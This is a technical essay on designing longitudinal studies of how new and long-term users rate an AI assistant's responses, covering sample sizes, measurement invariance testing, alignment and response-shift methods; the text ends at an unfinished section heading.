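Long-term users may get better responses than new users even to similar requests, so comparing ratings within the same task may not remove differences in response quality. Anthropic found that long-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow task, and 4 after the analysts also controlled for the model, type of use and country. Claude judged success from the conversations, so this is not a measure of satisfaction. But if users rate successful conversations 80 on average and unsuccessful ones 40, a 4-percentage-point higher success rate would raise long-term users' average rating by 1.6 points, even if everyone used the scale identically.

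Anthropic suggests that people may learn to get more from Claude with practice, but acknowledges that early joiners may be more technical and that it has no data on people who left. The differences between new and long-standing users therefore describe well who uses Claude for what, but they are much weaker evidence that any individual's tasks change.

The day of the week can distort comparisons between new and long-term users. According to Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report, personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. If new users rate mostly on Saturdays and long-term users mostly on Tuesdays, the developer will wrongly attribute some of the effect of the day to tenure.

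Memory also changes what long-term users are rating, because the assistant has more to remember about them. Turning memory off for everyone makes the responses comparable, but removes something that long-term users may value. The developer should use responses without memory to study how people rate, and run a separate trial that randomly turns memory on or off to measure how much long-term users value it.

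### Showing everyone the same responses

A workable study needs a fixed set of prompts and saved responses. A developer could start with twelve prompts, some typical of new users and some of long-term ones, and save a response to each from two model versions. It should generate the responses with memory and personal instructions off, and avoid questions whose correct answers will change within a year. The 24 responses need to vary in quality, and some should be warm but inaccurate, others accurate but cold. If every response is excellent, the ratings will cluster at the top of the scale and reveal little about raters' standards or priorities.

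Each participant then rates one response to every prompt. The developer hides the model version's name and assigns the version at random for each prompt, so that neither group sees more responses from the newer model. Participants rate on a separate page because an assistant that remembered the session might adapt to it. To compare ratings of live conversations as well, the developer must randomise the version there too, which means keeping the old model running for some users after an update.

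Every response needs at least four rating questions, such as how helpful, accurate and clear it is, and how willing the participant would be to act on it. Three questions give six variances and covariances, and a model with one latent variable has six parameters (three loadings and three error variances), so it fits perfectly whether or not it is right. Four questions give ten variances and covariances for eight parameters, which leaves two degrees of freedom for testing the model's fit. The wording, order and scale of the questions must stay the same throughout the study.

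A saved response can become less useful to the person rating it, even though its text stays the same. Ana, for example, needs a basic explanation of her rental contract less after a year. The developer can instead ask her to judge the explanation for a first-time tenant, which should reduce this problem but makes her rating less like one she would give in ordinary use. Including responses with a known factual error also helps, since they may later serve as anchors if the evidence supports using them that way.

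The same people rate the same responses again after three months and after a year. A small subgroup also repeats the task within a week, to show how much ratings vary when people have had little time to change. At the three-month and one-year rounds, the developer also recruits a group of new users and a group of long-term users who have not taken part before. If the new users rate the saved responses as the original newcomers did, the simplest explanation is that neither the date nor the type of person joining has affected the ratings, although the two effects could still cancel out. If the long-term users' ratings differ from those of returning participants who started using the system at the same time, the study itself may have changed the returning participants, or those who returned may have been unusual.

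Users who have left should receive the same invitation and payment as everyone else. They don't have to reopen their accounts, because the study page contains everything they need to rate. The developer can also ask why they left, to help separate people who disliked the responses from those who changed jobs or could no longer afford a subscription.

### How many people to recruit

Suppose the developer wants to detect a difference of 3 points between newcomers and long-term users, about the size of the changes in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 22, an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level requires

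$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 22^2}{3^2} \approx 840$$

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the difference to 1.5 points would quadruple the number to almost 3,400.

This calculation is for one rating per person. Averaging twelve ratings from each person reduces the noise, but not twelvefold, because some people rate everything generously. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, about 300 people per group would be enough to compare overall averages.

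The larger number is still useful because the developer will also want to know which responses the groups rate differently. Only half of each group, or 420 people, sees any particular response, which is enough to reliably detect a gap of about 4 points. If the developer used 40 prompts instead of twelve and still asked each person to rate twelve responses, about 126 people per group would see each response, and the smallest reliably detectable gap would be nearly 8 points. A larger set of prompts represents real use better, but the developer learns less about each response.

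Each group must still have 840 participants at the end. If 60% return after a year, the developer needs to start with 1,400 per group.

### Tenure or exposure

Tenure is a better variable than exposure for forming the groups. The developer knows it in advance, and it grows at the same rate for everyone who stays. People who like the responses will probably build up exposure faster because they return more often, so heavy users may give higher ratings than light users from the beginning, even if using the system doesn't change anyone's ratings.

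The amount someone has used the system is more closely tied than account age to what might change their ratings. A person who opened an account two years ago and has used the system four times has had little chance to develop new standards. A "new" user may also have spent years with a competitor's assistant, so researchers should ask participants which other assistants they have used and how often.

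I would group users by tenure, then compare ratings within each group by the number of sessions before the first rating. If ratings differ with tenure but hardly with the number of sessions, a difference between joining cohorts becomes a more plausible explanation than an effect of use. Dropping light users would distort this comparison. For the survey in its June report, Anthropic excluded respondents with fewer than five sessions in the study period, which was a reasonable way to reduce noise in describing how each person uses Claude. In a study of tenure, the same rule would remove many newcomers and leave only the most active ones.

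### Cost, privacy and being observed

Cooper and Zafiroglu paid survey participants recruited through the research platform Prolific the equivalent of £9 an hour. At that rate, a 20-minute session costs £3, so paying 2,800 people in the first wave would cost £8,400. A year later, 1,680 returning participants and two fresh groups of 840 would cost another £10,080, bringing the total to about £18,500. The three-month wave, platform fees and staff time would add to this, and professional users may want more than £9 an hour. Even so, the payments are small compared with the cost of training a model on ratings the developer has misinterpreted.

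The fixed responses also protect privacy, since researchers don't need to read anyone's conversations. They need only each participant's ratings, joining date and session count, and a way to recognise the same participant later. Studying the tasks people use the system for requires more data. The June Economic Index report linked about 9,700 people's survey answers to their Claude use through a system designed to protect privacy. Anthropic has also let three outside institutions run studies on its usage data, with an extra privacy audit of what they received.

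Consent should cover contact after someone closes their account. Anthropic's privacy notice for its research interviews is a partial precedent. In it, the company tells participants that it may combine their answers with summaries of their usage and analyse repeated interviews to see how their views change. For long studies, Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets people revise their choices as the study goes on. Those who withdraw will be missing from later waves, so the developer should report how many people withdrew from each group.

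People may behave differently when they know they are being studied. Mitchell and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of controlled trials, along with dropout and unrepresentative volunteers. A participant who has to score accuracy twelve times may start checking facts in their own chats. More frequent sessions make this more likely and also drive people away. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this trade-off as a central difficulty of long-term research. The developer can measure the effect by inviting a random half of the participants to the three-month session and everyone to the one-year session. If people who attended both sessions rate more strictly at one year than those who attended only the second, the extra session probably made some of them stricter.

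## Comparing new and long-term users on several rating questions

Once new and long-term users have rated the same saved responses on several questions, a developer can test whether the two groups' answers are comparable. The standard method, multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, fits the measurement equation to both groups at once. It first lets each group have its own loadings and intercepts, then requires more and more of them to be equal. If a requirement makes the model fit noticeably worse, the groups probably differ in the loadings or intercepts it set equal.

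The simplest version needs one row per person and one column per question. Each participant in the study described above rates twelve responses, so the developer can average each person's twelve answers to each question. The latent variable is then how much the person approves of these responses in general. It also includes any habit of giving high numbers, because such a habit raises every answer just as approval does.

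The software works from each group's averages, variances and covariances. For questions j and k in group g, the model predicts

$$\text{average}_{jg} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\alpha_g \qquad\qquad \text{covariance}_{jk,g} = \lambda_{jg}\,\lambda_{kg}\,\psi_g$$

Here τ is an intercept, λ is a loading, α is the group's average approval, and ψ is the variance of approval within the group. A question's variance also includes its error variance.

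### Why the form needs four questions

As the count of parameters showed, a developer needs a fourth question to test whether a single latent variable explains the answers. The algebra shows why. If we set the variance of approval to 1 and write c₁₂ for the covariance between questions 1 and 2, the loading of question 1 follows from

$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

The other two loadings have similar formulas, so the model can almost always reproduce three positive covariances exactly. A fourth question gives more than one way to calculate each loading, and the results agree only if

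$$c_{12}\,c_{34} = c_{13}\,c_{24} = c_{14}\,c_{23}$$

These two equalities are the two degrees of freedom, and real ratings can violate them.

Suppose newcomers rate how helpful, accurate, likeable and engaging responses are, and every pair of ratings correlates at 0.5. The four ratings can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives 0.25 each time, as a single latent variable predicts. Long-term users' ratings for "helpful" and "accurate" correlate at 0.6, as do their ratings for "likeable" and "engaging", but every other pair correlates at only 0.2. Their products are 0.36, 0.04 and 0.04, so one latent variable can't explain their ratings. Newcomers seem to report one overall impression, while long-term users distinguish how useful a response is from how pleasant it is.

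If the developer had not asked about accuracy, a single latent variable would have fitted the long-term users' ratings perfectly, with loadings of about 0.26 for "helpful" and 0.77 for the other two questions. The developer would have concluded that "helpful" was a poor question for long-term users, although it measured something else they cared about. The month-long trial of warm and cool models used three sliders, so the ratings from any one session could not have tested whether one latent variable was enough.

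### Four levels of equality

**Configural** invariance requires the same questions to reflect the same latent variables in both groups, but lets all the numbers differ between them. By itself, it doesn't allow any comparison of scores. It fails in the example where newcomers have one overall impression and long-term users have two. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that such a failure means either that the groups' answers reflect different constructs or that the questions measuring the same construct differ between the groups.

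According to *Comparing RMSEA-Based Indices for Assessing Measurement Invariance in Confirmatory Factor Models*, the procedure should end if this model fits poorly, because the later levels all assume that it is right. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that researchers have long tended to accept the model without properly testing it.

**Metric** invariance also requires equal loadings. If it holds, the developer can compare how approval relates to other variables in each group, such as whether it rises with the number of sessions. Suppose it fails because each unit of approval adds 10 points to newcomers' engagement ratings but only 4 to long-term users'. If both groups have an intercept of 50, newcomers give 80 and long-term users give 62 to a response that both value at 3, but both groups give 50 to a response they value at 0. No fixed correction to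 long-term users' ratings would work for both responses.

**Scalar** invariance also requires equal intercepts and allows the developer to compare the groups' average approval. It fails if long-term users give lower engagement ratings than newcomers who approve of the responses just as much. The developer can also compare averages of raw ratings if the answers behave like continuous measurements, as those on a 0–100 slider roughly do.

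**Strict** invariance also requires equal error variances, meaning that ratings are equally noisy in both groups. This matters when a developer uses individual ratings. Suppose both groups think a response deserves 70, but the error has a standard deviation of 20 points for newcomers and 10 for long-term users. If errors are normally distributed, about 16% of newcomers will rate the response above 90, compared with 2% of long-term users. A developer who trained only on responses rated above 90 would therefore select this one about seven times as often from newcomers, even though both groups' average rating is 70.

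With four questions and two groups, the configural model has four degrees of freedom. Equal loadings add three, equal intercepts another three, and equal error variances four. Making all four loadings equal adds only three because approval can then vary more in one group than in the other. Making all four intercepts equal also adds only three because the groups' average approval can then differ.

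### The same averages with different anchors

Suppose new and long-term users give these average ratings to the same responses, and every loading is 1 in both groups, so that approval is in rating points:

| | Helpful | Likeable | Engaging | Average of the three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New users | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Long-term users | 72 | 72 | 66 | 70 |

Long-term users' ratings are 2 points higher than new users' on two questions and 4 points lower on the third. Scalar invariance therefore fails, because the difference would be the same on every question if all the intercepts were equal. A developer who looked only at the overall average would conclude that nothing differs, because the differences cancel out.

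To measure the difference in approval, the developer needs an anchor, which is a question that it assumes has the same intercept in both groups:

| Anchor | Approval | Helpful intercept | Likeable intercept | Engaging intercept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpful | +2 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Engaging | −4 | +6 | +6 | 0 |

With "helpful" as the anchor, long-term users approve of the responses slightly more than new users do but grade engagement more strictly. With "engaging" as the anchor, they approve of the responses less but grade helpfulness and likeability more generously. Both interpretations reproduce the six averages exactly, as does any other difference in approval, *a*, if the intercepts for helpfulness, likeability and engagement differ by 2 − *a*, 2 − *a* and −4 − *a*. More participants would make the averages more precise but wouldn't help choose between the anchors.

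The agreement between "helpful" and "likeable" is some reason to prefer the 2-point rise, because that explanation requires only one intercept to have changed. But two intercepts can easily change together. For example, people who have grown fond of an assistant might rate it generously on both helpfulness and likeability.

Better evidence has to come from outside these three questions. The developer could check whether long-term users rate the helpfulness of the saved responses with known errors more leniently than new users do. It could also interview people about what they compare a response with when they call it engaging. If long-term users mention novels and podcasts while newcomers mention search engines, it becomes more plausible that long-term users have a stricter standard for engagement. The developer could also look at behaviour. People whose approval has fallen by 4 points should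 save or reuse fewer responses, though long-term users may also reuse fewer because they already know the material.

The developer could also ask more questions about engagement, such as whether people wanted to keep reading. If those ratings also fall by about 6 points relative to the helpfulness ratings, the word "engaging" probably isn't causing the drop. Long-term users may really find the responses less absorbing and slightly more useful. The developer should then report engagement and usefulness separately, because an average of the two would hide both changes.

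None of these analyses can detect a standard that has changed equally on every question. If long-term users rated everything 10 points lower only because they had become stricter, scalar invariance would still hold, and the model would estimate their approval as 10 points lower. This is a serious limitation because general strictness is one of the most obvious ways experience might affect ratings. Passing an invariance test makes it less likely that particular questions work differently for the two groups, but ruling out general strictness requires an anchor that does not depend on how people use the rating scale.

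### Partial invariance and alignment

In partial invariance, the developer holds the parameters of most questions equal across the groups and lets the others differ. Here it would let the intercept of "engaging" differ and estimate approval from the other two questions. *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) reviewed how psychologists run these tests and found that about a third reported partial invariance.

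A common way to find the questions to free is to start with everything equal, release the constraint whose removal would improve the fit most, and repeat. However, each step assumes that all the remaining constraints are correct, so this method can free the wrong questions when several differ. A safer method compares every pair of questions, which takes ten comparisons for five questions. In the example, "helpful" and "likeable" agree, but "engaging" disagrees with both, so the largest compatible set is the first two.

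The developer should also check which anchor its software uses. Common programs fix the first question's loading to 1 in every group. If that loading actually differs between groups, the other questions can appear to have changed when they haven't.

Pairwise comparisons become laborious when the developer has many groups to compare, such as people who joined in each of twelve months. The alignment method automates the search. It first fits the configural model, giving each cohort its own loadings and intercepts. It then chooses an average and a variance of approval for each cohort so that most loadings and intercepts nearly match across cohorts and only a few differ substantially. This leaves the fit unchanged because it affects only how the model divides each cohort's ratings between approval and the measurement. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*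 applies this method to an eight-question depression questionnaire.

Alignment penalises each difference by roughly its square root, so one large difference adds less to the total penalty than several moderate ones. In the worked example, assuming a 2-point rise in approval leaves one 6-point difference in intercepts, for a penalty of √6, or 2.4. Assuming no change leaves differences of 2, 2 and 4, for a penalty of 4.8, and assuming a 4-point fall gives 4.9. Alignment would therefore estimate a 2-point rise. If the developer penalised the squares of the differences instead, the totals would be 36 for the rise, 24 for no change and 72 for the fall, so the best estimate would be no change.

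So alignment still requires a choice of anchor. It assumes that most questions work the same way and a few are exceptions, which may be wrong if long experience slightly changes how every question works. Simulations suggest that alignment gives reliable comparisons when no more than about a quarter of the questions work differently. With partial invariance or alignment, different comparisons can also depend on different questions. For example, the January and June cohorts might differ in approval mainly on "helpful", and the June and December cohorts mainly on "engaging", which would make the three hard to rank.

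### How much worse the fit can get

Real ratings never satisfy these equalities exactly, so researchers need a rule for how much worse the fit can get before they reject the equalities. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the observed averages and covariances are from those the model predicts. If it increases significantly when the equalities are imposed, that is evidence against them, but the result depends heavily on how many people gave ratings.

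Suppose each person rates one response on three questions with loadings of 1, and both approval and each question's error have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 100 people per group, the test has slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting the 6-point shift in the "engaging" intercept, and with 840 per group it is almost certain to detect it. With 10,000 per group, it would usually detect even a one-point shift, which changes the average of the three questions by only a third of a point. In a study as large as a product's user base, the test would therefore reject almost any constraint.

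Researchers therefore also use indexes that depend less on sample size:

- The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the questions are unrelated, with 1 as a perfect score.
- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom.
- The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is a typical difference between the observed and predicted correlations.

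In 2002, Cheung and Rensvold used simulations to propose the most common rule, which is to reject the added constraints if the CFI falls by more than .01. Chen (2007), in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*, ran further simulations and recommended cutoffs for several indexes. *Determinants of higher education teachers' intention to use technology-based exams* lists these cutoffs as a fall of .01 in the CFI, combined with either a rise of .015 in the RMSEA or a rise in the SRMR of .030 when testing equal loadings and .015 at the later levels. The SRMR limit is looser for loadings because Chen found the index more sensitive to differences in loadings than to differences in intercepts or error variances.

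The .01 rule can be too lenient for this purpose. Under the assumptions above, a 6-point shift in one of the three intercepts lowers the CFI by about .04, which clearly fails the rule, while a one-point shift lowers it by .001. The CFI falls by .01 when the shift reaches about 3 points, regardless of sample size. A developer could therefore find "invariance" under this rule and miss an intercept shift as large as the effect it set out to detect. The error in approval would then be about one point if the developer treated all three questions as equal, but 3 points if it used the shifted question as its only anchor.

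Chen also found that when the differences between the groups all go in the same direction, the fit can get worse and then improve as more questions differ. For example, suppose the intercepts differ because long-term users are stricter by the same amount on some of four questions. The misfit is proportional to 0.75 if they are stricter on one question, 1 if on two, 0.75 if on three, and 0 if on all four. With three stricter questions, the one that stayed the same looks like the exception. The size of the misfit is therefore not enough to tell how many questions differ.

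According to Chen, unequal group sizes make changes in the fit indexes smaller, so a study with many newcomers and few long-term users will tend to find invariance more easily. Putnick and Bornstein found that studies reporting indexes such as the CFI achieved higher levels of invariance. This could mean that the indexes are more lenient than the chi-squared test, or that researchers prefer to report whichever criterion their data meet. Choosing the criterion in advance prevents such selective reporting. Because the indexes may be lenient, the developer should also estimate each intercept difference in rating points and decide how large a difference would matter.

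### Star ratings and other ordered answers

Many products ask for one to five stars rather than a position on a slider. A model for ordered answers assumes that people have a continuous reaction and convert it to stars at thresholds, such as the point at which three stars become four. Long-term users might keep the same thresholds for one to four stars but require a much better response for five. An intercept moves the whole scale up or down, so it can't represent this change properly, but separate thresholds for new and long-term users can.

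*Assessment of Pain-Related Fear in Indigenous Australian Populations* describes one common procedure for such answers, in which researchers first make the thresholds equal across groups, then the loadings, and then the intercepts. Much of this procedure works only for questions with at least three possible answers, so thumbs ratings, which have only one threshold, need a different approach.

Noise can lower the average star rating of a good response, as careless ratings did on the slider. Suppose the average reaction to a response is 1 in both groups, and everyone adds a star as their reaction passes each of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If the error in reactions has a standard deviation of 1 for long-term users and 2 for newcomers, long-term users give 3.93 stars on average and newcomers give 3.67.

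*Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that researchers commonly overlook a limit of scalar invariance. When questions have at least three ordered answers, scalar invariance allows researchers to compare latent averages if they have specified the model correctly, but not necessarily average star ratings. A developer who wants to compare average star ratings should therefore test strict invariance too.

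### The nearest published test

No published study appears to have tested ratings of AI responses for invariance by length of use. The closest is AlShakhsi, Yankouskaya and colleagues' *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale*, which compared frequent and less frequent users of language models. In the study, 576 people in China rated their agreement with five statements from 0 to 10. Two statements measured acceptance ("I trust them" and "They will benefit humankind") and three measured fear ("I fear them", "They will destroy humankind" and "They will cause many job losses"). Participants answered once about language models in general and once about the one they used most.

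The researchers divided participants at the median frequency of use, which was 7 out of 10, into a low-use group of 423 and a high-use group of 153. They concluded that all four levels of invariance held for both versions. None of the chi-squared tests found a significant loss of fit, but the changes in the CFI were less reassuring:

| Subject of the questions | After equal loadings | After equal intercepts | After equal error variances |
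|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Language models in general | −.006 | −.012 | +.043 |
| The person's main model | −.019 | +.008 | +.015 |

In their methods section, AlShakhsi and colleagues said they would accept a fall in the CFI of up to .010. It fell by .012 when they made the intercepts equal on the general version, and by .019 when they made the loadings equal on the other version. In their results section, they gave the limit as .010–.020 and counted both as passes. The configural model for the general version was also doubtful. Its Tucker–Lewis index, another measure of fit, was .850, below the minimum of .90 that the researchers had set for good fit.

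Model fit improved a lot when the researchers made the error variances equal, with the chi-squared statistic falling from 32.73 to 27.29. This is odd because extra constraints can't bring a model closer to the data. The likely reason is that the software adjusts each model's statistic for non-normal answers, by an amount that differs between models. If so, the CFI changes in the table, including the two that exceeded the original limit, partly reflect changes in the adjustment. The chi-squared difference tests account for the adjustment, but with only 153 people in the smaller group they could easily miss a moderate difference.

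The uneven groups would also have made changes in the indexes smaller, as Chen's simulations showed. The fear questions were not very reliable either. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was .54 for the general version and .55 for the other, so nearly half of the variation in total scores may have been noise.

Even a perfect result would be weak evidence about whether new and long-term users rate responses the same way. Someone can trust language models in general and still grade individual answers harshly. How often someone uses a model is also different from how long they have been using it. AlShakhsi and colleagues excluded people who never used language models, and describe even their low-use group as moderate-to-frequent users. Their study therefore gives modest evidence that heavy and moderate users understand these five statements similarly, but it can't show whether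 response ratings change after a person's first few weeks.

### Whether failed invariance rules out a comparison

Many survey researchers treat scalar invariance as a condition for comparing averages. The political scientist Christian Welzel has argued for years that this is a mistake. In a 2016 reply published by Maksim Rudnev as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel objects to rejecting a measure because its questions don't fit together when the measure is strongly related to what it should predict. In 2021, he and three colleagues published *Non-Invariance? An Overstated Problem with Misconceived Causes*, about surveys that compare values across cultures. Its main claim is that failures of invariance are an arithmetic consequence of large differences between groups on scales with fixed ends. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert defend this claim in *Against the Mainstream* (2022).

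The arithmetic is correct. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings that average 70 can have a standard deviation of up to 46 points, but ratings that average 95 can't have one above 22. If newcomers rate nearly everything close to 100, their answers can't vary together much, so their loadings may look weaker than long-term users' even if both groups understand the questions in the same way. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that models for ordered answers can handle ratings near the end of a scale. Using saved responses of varied quality also reduces the problem. It would hardly affect the worked example, where all the averages are between 66 and 72.

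Researchers also disagree more deeply about what a score is. In the measurement equation, approval causes the answers, so people who approve more tend to give higher ratings on all the questions. Welzel and his colleagues regard cultural values as combinations that researchers define, much as economists define a price index. Bread and fuel can both belong in a price index even if their prices do not rise together. If a developer defined quality as the average of helpfulness, likeability and engagement, new and long-term users in the example would both score 70, and it would not be a fault that different combinations of ratings produced that score. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's group gives too little theoretical justification for treating values this way and ignores how much harder it makes the measure to validate.

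Either view could be reasonable for preference ratings. A developer may decide that a third of its reward should come from engagement, however engagement relates to helpfulness. But this does not solve the problem of changed standards. If long-term users find the responses as engaging as newcomers do and have only become stricter, their score of 66 is still misleading, and so is an index that includes it.

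Welzel and his colleagues propose checking instead whether scores relate to other measures as theory predicts. If approval ratings predicted whether people return the next week equally well among new and long-term users, that would be good evidence that the ratings measure something important in both groups. But subtracting 10 points from every long-term user's rating would leave the correlation the same, so we can't conclude from it that the averages are comparable. Meuleman and colleagues also object that such checks already assume the scores are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, though they share the concern about relying too narrowly on individual statistical tools.

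Cross-cultural researchers can also check whether countries with higher average scores differ in the expected ways. This check is nearly useless with only two groups of users, because a line can always be drawn through two points. The developer would need many cohorts, and they would have to differ in approval for reasons other than how long they had used the system.

A developer could also reject the requirement without treating the score as an index. A medical trial can report a drug's average effect even if the drug works better for some patients than for others. Similarly, a developer could report the average difference across the three questions, which is zero in the example, even though the differences vary by question. Dropping "engaging" because its results differ from the others would be a mistake if losing interest in the responses is part of what the developer wants to measure.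 The statistics can't show whether the question is biased or reflects a real difference.

This argument is persuasive about dropping questions, but an average difference in ratings is still not necessarily a difference in approval. The developer can report the zero as a description of the ratings. To draw any conclusion about approval, it must assume something about the intercepts. In the example, the estimate ranges from a 4-point fall to a 2-point rise depending on the anchor.

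A failed test can be useful even if the developer never settles on an anchor. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* recommends treating invariance as a question of cause and effect, with diagrams of what influences each answer. In the example, length of use seems to affect at least one answer in some way other than through approval. The developer can investigate how by interviewing people or changing the question. In the meantime, it should report the range from −4 to +2 and avoid any decision that depends on whether approval rose or fell.

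## Following the same users over time

A developer who compares newcomers with long-term users is comparing different people. If the newcomers rate the same saved responses again a year later, the developer can test whether the questions worked the same way for them both times.

The data still have one row per person, but each question now has a column for each occasion, so four questions asked in week one and month twelve make eight columns. Approval in week one and approval in month twelve are separate latent variables that can correlate. The four levels of invariance and the fit criteria stay the same, but the developer now requires loadings and intercepts to be equal across occasions.

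The errors need different treatment because a person's errors on a repeated question correlate. Someone who thinks only a novel can be engaging will rate engagement low both times, however much they approve of the responses. Suppose approval in week one correlates at 0.5 with approval a year later, the errors have the same variance as approval, and half of the error variance comes from lasting quirks like this one. If all the loadings are equal and the developer leaves the error correlations out of the model, it counts the quirks as part of approval and estimates the correlation at 0.63 instead of 0.5.

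Asking the same people twice also makes a change easier to detect. If ratings have a standard deviation of 22 and people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.5, a study needs about 420 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change. A study that compares two separate groups needs about 840 people in each group for the same chance.

Following the same users prevents differences between stayers and leavers from being mistaken for change, but dropout can still bias the result if it depends on how much users' ratings change. Suppose 50 of 100 users come to rate the responses 10 points lower and the other 50 don't change, so the average fall is 5 points. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second leave, the remaining 20 and 40 users have an average fall of only 3.3 points. The developer can keep the leavers' first ratings in the statistical model, which corrects for any dropout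 that those ratings predict. This doesn't correct for the loss of people who were content in week one, grew stricter in month five and left in month six.

### Alpha, beta and gamma change

The distinction between a change in people and a change in their yardstick comes from research on workplaces. Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager studied programmes for improving organisations, which researchers usually evaluated by giving employees the same questionnaire before and after. In 1976 they separated three kinds of change:

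- Alpha change is a real change, measured on a scale that has stayed the same.
- Beta change means that people have stretched or shifted the scale, so a 4 out of 7 no longer stands for what it did.
- Gamma change means that people have redefined what they are rating. An employee may call her team open before a course on communication and closed after it because the course has changed what she means by "open".

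Health researchers met the same problem when seriously ill patients rated their quality of life. In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz proposed a theory of three types of response shift. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2021) summarises them. Recalibration is a change in a person's standards, reprioritisation is a change in their priorities, and reconceptualisation is a change in what the construct means to them. Recalibration corresponds roughly to beta change and reconceptualisation to gamma change, while reprioritisation has no exact counterpart in the 1976 scheme. Ana's stricter grading is an example of recalibration, her turn from warmth to accuracy of reprioritisation, and her new understanding of "good" of reconceptualisation.

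### Oort's procedure

Oort (2005), in *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change*, connected each type to part of the measurement equation:

| Type of shift | Sign in the model | Possible example in ratings of AI responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reconceptualisation | A question starts or stops reflecting the latent variable | "Likeable" no longer has anything to do with approval |
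| Reprioritisation | A loading gets larger or smaller | "Accurate" follows approval more closely than before |
| Recalibration | An intercept changes | "Engaging" gets lower ratings at the same level of approval |

Oort also counted a change in error variance as a kind of recalibration. In their 2021 guide, Verdam and colleagues call this distinction unnecessary because error variances don't affect the estimated change in averages. Error variances still matter to a developer who selects individual ratings for training.

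The procedure has four steps. The developer starts with a model that fits the data from both occasions without requiring loadings or intercepts to be equal between them. The developer then constrains all the loadings and intercepts to be equal over time and checks whether the fit gets significantly worse. If it doesn't, there is no evidence of response shift and the search ends. With four questions, this step adds six constraints. The single overall test comes first because testing six independent constraints separately at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time.

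If the overall test fails, the developer looks for loadings and intercepts to free one at a time, as in a search for partial invariance. The developer then keeps the detected shifts in the model and compares average approval on the two occasions. The difference between this result and the one from the fully constrained model shows how much the shifts had distorted the estimated change in approval.

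The search requires judgement because freeing either of two intercepts may improve the fit equally, and freeing one may make freeing the other unnecessary. Verdam and colleagues give the example of questions about family relations and friendships, where only knowledge of the patients could justify choosing one. They recommend trying several sequences and trusting the shifts that appear repeatedly. The answer can still depend on the method. Oort's procedure and an alternative based on item response theory gave quite different results on the same data from 669 hospital patients.

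Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2015), in *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change*, applied the procedure to 485 cancer patients' answers to the SF-36, a common health questionnaire, before and after treatment began. The patients' physical health declined overall, but they reported fewer limitations with bathing and dressing than their answers to the other physical questions implied. The difference was about half a standard deviation. They also reported less nervousness, but more pain and less happiness, than their other answers implied.

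Verdam and colleagues classify these differences as recalibration. The patients may have changed their standards for bathing, or the treatment may have made climbing stairs harder while hardly affecting bathing. Either would produce the same statistical result, because the model defines recalibration relative to the other questions about the same construct. If users rate the same saved AI response each time, different ratings can't be explained by the response becoming more accurate but no more engaging. The user's situation can still change in ways that affect some questions more than others.

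For star ratings, the developer can first check whether the thresholds between the stars have moved. Verdam and colleagues do this for each question before they fit the latent variable, and the check needs at least four answer categories.

### A one-point fall that hides a five-point rise

Suppose a group of users rates the same responses in week one and month twelve. Their average ratings for "helpful", "accurate" and "clear" each rise by 5 points, while "engaging" falls by one. The first three questions keep loadings of 1 and the same intercepts, so average approval has risen by 5 points. The model for "engaging" is:

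| | Week one | Month twelve |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average approval | 0 | 5 |
| Loading | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Intercept | 70 | 66 |
| Average rating | 70 | 69 |

In month twelve, the covariance of "engaging" with each of the other questions is 60% of their covariances with one another, so its loading is 0.6. A 5-point rise in approval should therefore raise the engagement rating by 3 points, to 73. The actual average is 69, so the intercept must have fallen by 4 points.

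Verdam and colleagues divide the change in an average rating into three parts. With μ for the average rating, τ for the intercept, λ for the loading and κ for average approval, and with average approval on the first occasion set to zero,

$$\mu_2-\mu_1 = (\tau_2-\tau_1) + (\lambda_2-\lambda_1)\,\kappa_2 + \lambda_1\kappa_2$$

Here that gives

$$-1 = -4 - 2 + 5$$

Recalibration lowers the average by 4 points and reprioritisation by 2, so despite a 5-point rise in approval, the average falls by 1 point. A developer who asked only how engaging the responses were would conclude that users had become slightly less satisfied.

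The split between −4 and −2 depends on where we set the zero of the approval scale, which is arbitrary. We could equally set average approval to 10 in week one and 15 in month twelve. The intercept would then be 60 both times, since 60 + 1.0 × 10 = 70 and 60 + 0.6 × 15 = 69. Recalibration would contribute nothing and reprioritisation −6. Both versions fit the data equally well and give a 5-point rise in approval. When a loading has changed, the developer should therefore report the combined −6 and put little weight on the split.

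The estimate of a 5-point rise also depends on the assumption that the other three questions kept their intercepts, so researchers still have to choose an anchor when they follow the same people.

### Whether a change in priorities is an error

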